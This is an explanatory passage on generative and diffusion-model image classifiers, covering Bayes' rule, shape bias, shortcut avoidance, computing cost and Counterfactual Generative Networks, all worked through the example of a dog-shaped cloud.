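Here p(k) is how common label k is, and p(x | k) is how probable picture x is among pictures with that label. Suppose 90% of the pictures in a collection show clouds and 10% show dogs, and one picture is three times as probable under "dog" as under "cloud". The probability of "dog" for that picture is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

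Diffusion models can't calculate p(x | k) exactly. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use the model's errors instead. They add noise to the picture, have the model predict that noise with the help of each label in turn, and repeat this with different noise. The label with the lowest average error wins, because it best accounts for the picture. If E_k is the average error for label k and all labels are equally common, the probabilities are approximately

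p(k | x) = exp(−E_k) / Σ_j exp(−E_j)

Suppose the dog-shaped cloud gives errors of 2 for "cloud", 3 for "dog" and 7 for both "shoe" and "snake". The probabilities are 0.72, 0.27, 0.005 and 0.005, the same as those from the ordinary classifier with logits of 5, 4, 0 and 0. These probabilities are just as ambiguous, and a generative classifier that returns one label per image can still output only one of "cloud" and "dog".

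Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that errors for the same text varied widely with the noise they happened to add. The difference between two texts' errors was much more stable when both used the same noise. The method is therefore good at comparing labels, but the error for "dog" alone, before the formula turns it into a share, is a poor measure of how much the image resembles a dog.

A single caption could name both a thing and its shape, as in "a cloud shaped like a dog". The model would have to distinguish the word for the thing from the word for the shape, since "a dog shaped like a cloud" contains the same words. The researchers tested this kind of ability on Winoground, a collection of paired pictures and captions such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". Their classifier matched the captions correctly for 38.5% of the pairs, compared with 28.2% for CLIP, 25% for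 guessing and 89.5% for people. It would probably still confuse the two cloud captions quite often.

### Shape bias and ambiguous figures

Generative classifiers rely on shape about as much as people do. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested three text-to-image models on the cue-conflict images. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with about 96% for people.

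Diffusion models may favor shape partly because they learn to remove noise, which hides fine texture more than large shapes. Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean pictures and to 78% when the test pictures were noisy too. But in the noisy test, its accuracy across 17 sets of distorted pictures fell from 56% to 43%, so much of this higher shape bias may come from losing texture. Noise can't be the full explanation, because Parti also has a high shape bias and isn't a diffusion model.

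Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the training goal while keeping the network design and training pictures the same. At one extreme, the network learned only to predict labels, and at the other, it learned only which pictures are probable. They compared the networks with people on six kinds of test, including shape bias, and the closest match was always a network trained on a mixture of the two goals. This is better evidence about the effect of generative training than a comparison between Imagen and ResNet-50, because those two models differ in many other ways.

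Their networks also use information that softmax discards. The probability of a picture is proportional to the sum of exp(z_k) over all labels, so lowering every logit by 4 makes the picture about 55 times less probable without changing the softmax outputs. This could help identify a picture that fits none of the labels, but the networks still have only one score for "dog", which covers both looking like a dog and being one.

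Jaini and colleagues also had image generators redraw four ambiguous pictures. Given the duck-rabbit and text naming one animal, the models drew a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, which matches how people see the picture. Given a rock that seemed to have a face, the models drew a face in the same place and pose. The researchers take this as evidence that the models "understand" certain illusions.

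Four pictures are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the test needs ordinary rocks for comparison, since a generator prompted to draw a face might put one on any rock. Muse, one of the models that redrew the pictures successfully, performed at about chance level as a classifier, so a model that can redraw a face in the right place may still be unable to use the resemblance to choose a label.

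### Learning more than the easiest cue

Generative training might help with lookalikes because the model has to learn about the whole image, not just the easiest cue. For a dog, that includes its fur as well as its outline.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on five datasets with misleading cues. The table gives accuracy on four of them, measured on either the hardest group of pictures or pictures from a new source. The middle column shows the best result from four other methods, including ordinary training.

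| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

The improvement was large on Waterbirds and negligible on CelebA. On the fifth dataset, online comments, the generative classifier did best on the hardest group but got only 79.8% right overall, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training. The researchers didn't tune any of the methods using knowledge of the misleading cue, which makes the comparison fairly realistic.

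They also studied a simple case with artificial data and concluded that generative classifiers prefer cues that vary little within a category. This makes a difference for the dog-shaped cloud. Let a be a number for doglike looks and m a number for doglike material, each averaging 1 for dogs and −1 for clouds. If both follow bell curves and vary independently within each category, a generative classifier's score for "dog" over "cloud" is

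score = 2a/σ_a² + 2m/σ_m²

where σ_a and σ_m measure how much each cue varies. The dog-shaped cloud has a = 1 and m = −1. If σ_a is 0.5 and σ_m is 0.25, its score is 8 − 32, or −24, and the classifier answers "cloud". If the two values are swapped, the score is +24 and the answer is "dog".

In ordinary training, photographs of real dogs and ordinary clouds don't determine how a classifier should weigh the two cues. A generative classifier gives more weight to the steadier cue, rather than following anyone's rule for what counts as a dog, so when looks are steadier, it will confidently call a dog-shaped cloud a dog.

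### The cost of comparing every label

A diffusion classifier has to run its network many times for every label. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues reduced the work by testing all the labels briefly, then testing the most promising ones further. For photographs of cats and dogs sorted by breed, they tried each label 25 times, then tried the best five another 225 times. This took 18 seconds per picture on one graphics card. An ImageNet picture, with 1,000 possible labels, took about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, classifying all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set would take about 19 months.

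Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, report that using the same noise for every label and dropping unlikely labels early can reduce computation by a factor of up to 1,000. Their method still typically needed tens of tests per label, and they consider that it requires too much computation for easy practical use.

Later work still treats computing time as a problem. *Noise Matters* (2025) reports how many hours its ImageNet experiments took on 32 graphics cards, and *BiGain* (2026) eliminates labels gradually, as Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues did. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also suggested using a fast ordinary classifier to remove the obviously wrong labels first. This could backfire for lookalikes, because a classifier that gives "dog" a tiny score for a dog-shaped cloud would remove the label that describes the resemblance.

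### Separate variables for shape and substance

To get two answers from a generative classifier, one can give the generator two labels. Let s be the shape of the thing and m its substance, meaning what it is. Bayes' rule then applies to each combination:

p(s, m | x) is proportional to p(s, m) p(x | s, m)

The table shows this calculation for the dog-shaped cloud, using invented numbers. "Fit" is how probable the picture is under each combination, relative to the first row.

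| Shape | Substance | How common | Fit | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Cloud | Cloud | 0.49 | 4 | 1.96 | 0.16 |
| Dog | Cloud | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.80 |
| Cloud | Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the rows with a dog's shape gives 0.84, and adding the rows with a cloud's substance gives 0.96. The program can therefore report that the thing is probably shaped like a dog and almost certainly a cloud. The two numbers can add up to more than one because the same thing can be both.

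The result depends on how common the program assumes dog-shaped clouds are. If the third row's 0.01 were 0.0001, its final probability would fall to about 0.04 and the program would report an ordinary cloud. If the program learned these frequencies from photographs in which shape and substance always matched, the value would be zero, and the program could never report a dog-shaped cloud, whatever the picture. The builders have to allow for unusual combinations deliberately, and the generator has to be able to draw them.

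Having two variables also multiplies the number of tests. Stable Diffusion averages about one second per test on ImageNet, and at that rate a million combinations of shape and substance would take more than 11 days per picture. A practical program would need to find the likely shapes and substances separately before testing combinations of them.

### Counterfactual Generative Networks

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator with three separate labels, for an object's shape, its texture and its background. One network draws the object's outline as a mask, another fills a picture with the object's texture, and a third draws a background with no object in it. A fixed formula combines them:

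picture = mask ⊙ texture + (1 − mask) ⊙ background

The picture shows the texture where the mask is 1 and the background where it is 0. During training, all three networks receive the same label and together learn to reproduce a picture from BigGAN, an existing image generator. Extra losses keep their roles separate. For example, one loss trains the background network to gradually remove the object.

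After training, the networks for shape, texture and background can each receive a different label. In one example, the generator combines the shape of a hyena dog with the texture of a school bus and the background for a snorkel. The 1,000 ImageNet labels allow a billion combinations, including many that no one has photographed, so the generator can supply the mismatched training pictures that ordinary collections lack.

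Sauer and Geiger used these pictures to train a ResNet-50 with three output heads, one for each property. For a picture of an ostrich with strawberry texture, the shape head should output "ostrich" and the texture head "strawberry". On the cue-conflict images, the shape head had a shape bias of 54.8% and the texture head 16.7%, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary network. Perfect heads would score 100% and 0%, so these heads separated shape from texture only partly. The heads' combined accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 74.0%, about two points below the ordinary network's.

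The method worked better on simple pictures. In one experiment, handwritten digits had textures and backgrounds that matched the digit in the training images but were random in the test images. An ordinary network got 10.1% right, about the same as guessing, while one also trained on the generated combinations got 85.7%.

None of these tests used natural lookalikes. A dog-shaped cloud seems a good candidate because it combines a dog's outline with a cloud's texture and a sky background. A face in an electrical outlet is harder because the "eyes" and "mouth" lie inside the outline, and the mask records only where the object is. Much of a cow mug's resemblance to a cow also comes from features inside its outline. The texture network might reproduce some of these features, since Sauer and Geiger designed it to keep local details such as eyes, but then part of the resemblance would come from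 the texture label.

Later papers criticise the fixed design. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) argues that the design can't handle cases where nobody knows in advance how many properties matter. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, also describes the method as computationally demanding because it relies on BigGAN. The objection to the design is more serious than the one about computation. Sauer and Geiger trained their system in 12 hours on one graphics card by starting from an existing BigGAN. But more computing power wouldn't help a generator that has no variable for the feature that makes an outlet look like a face.
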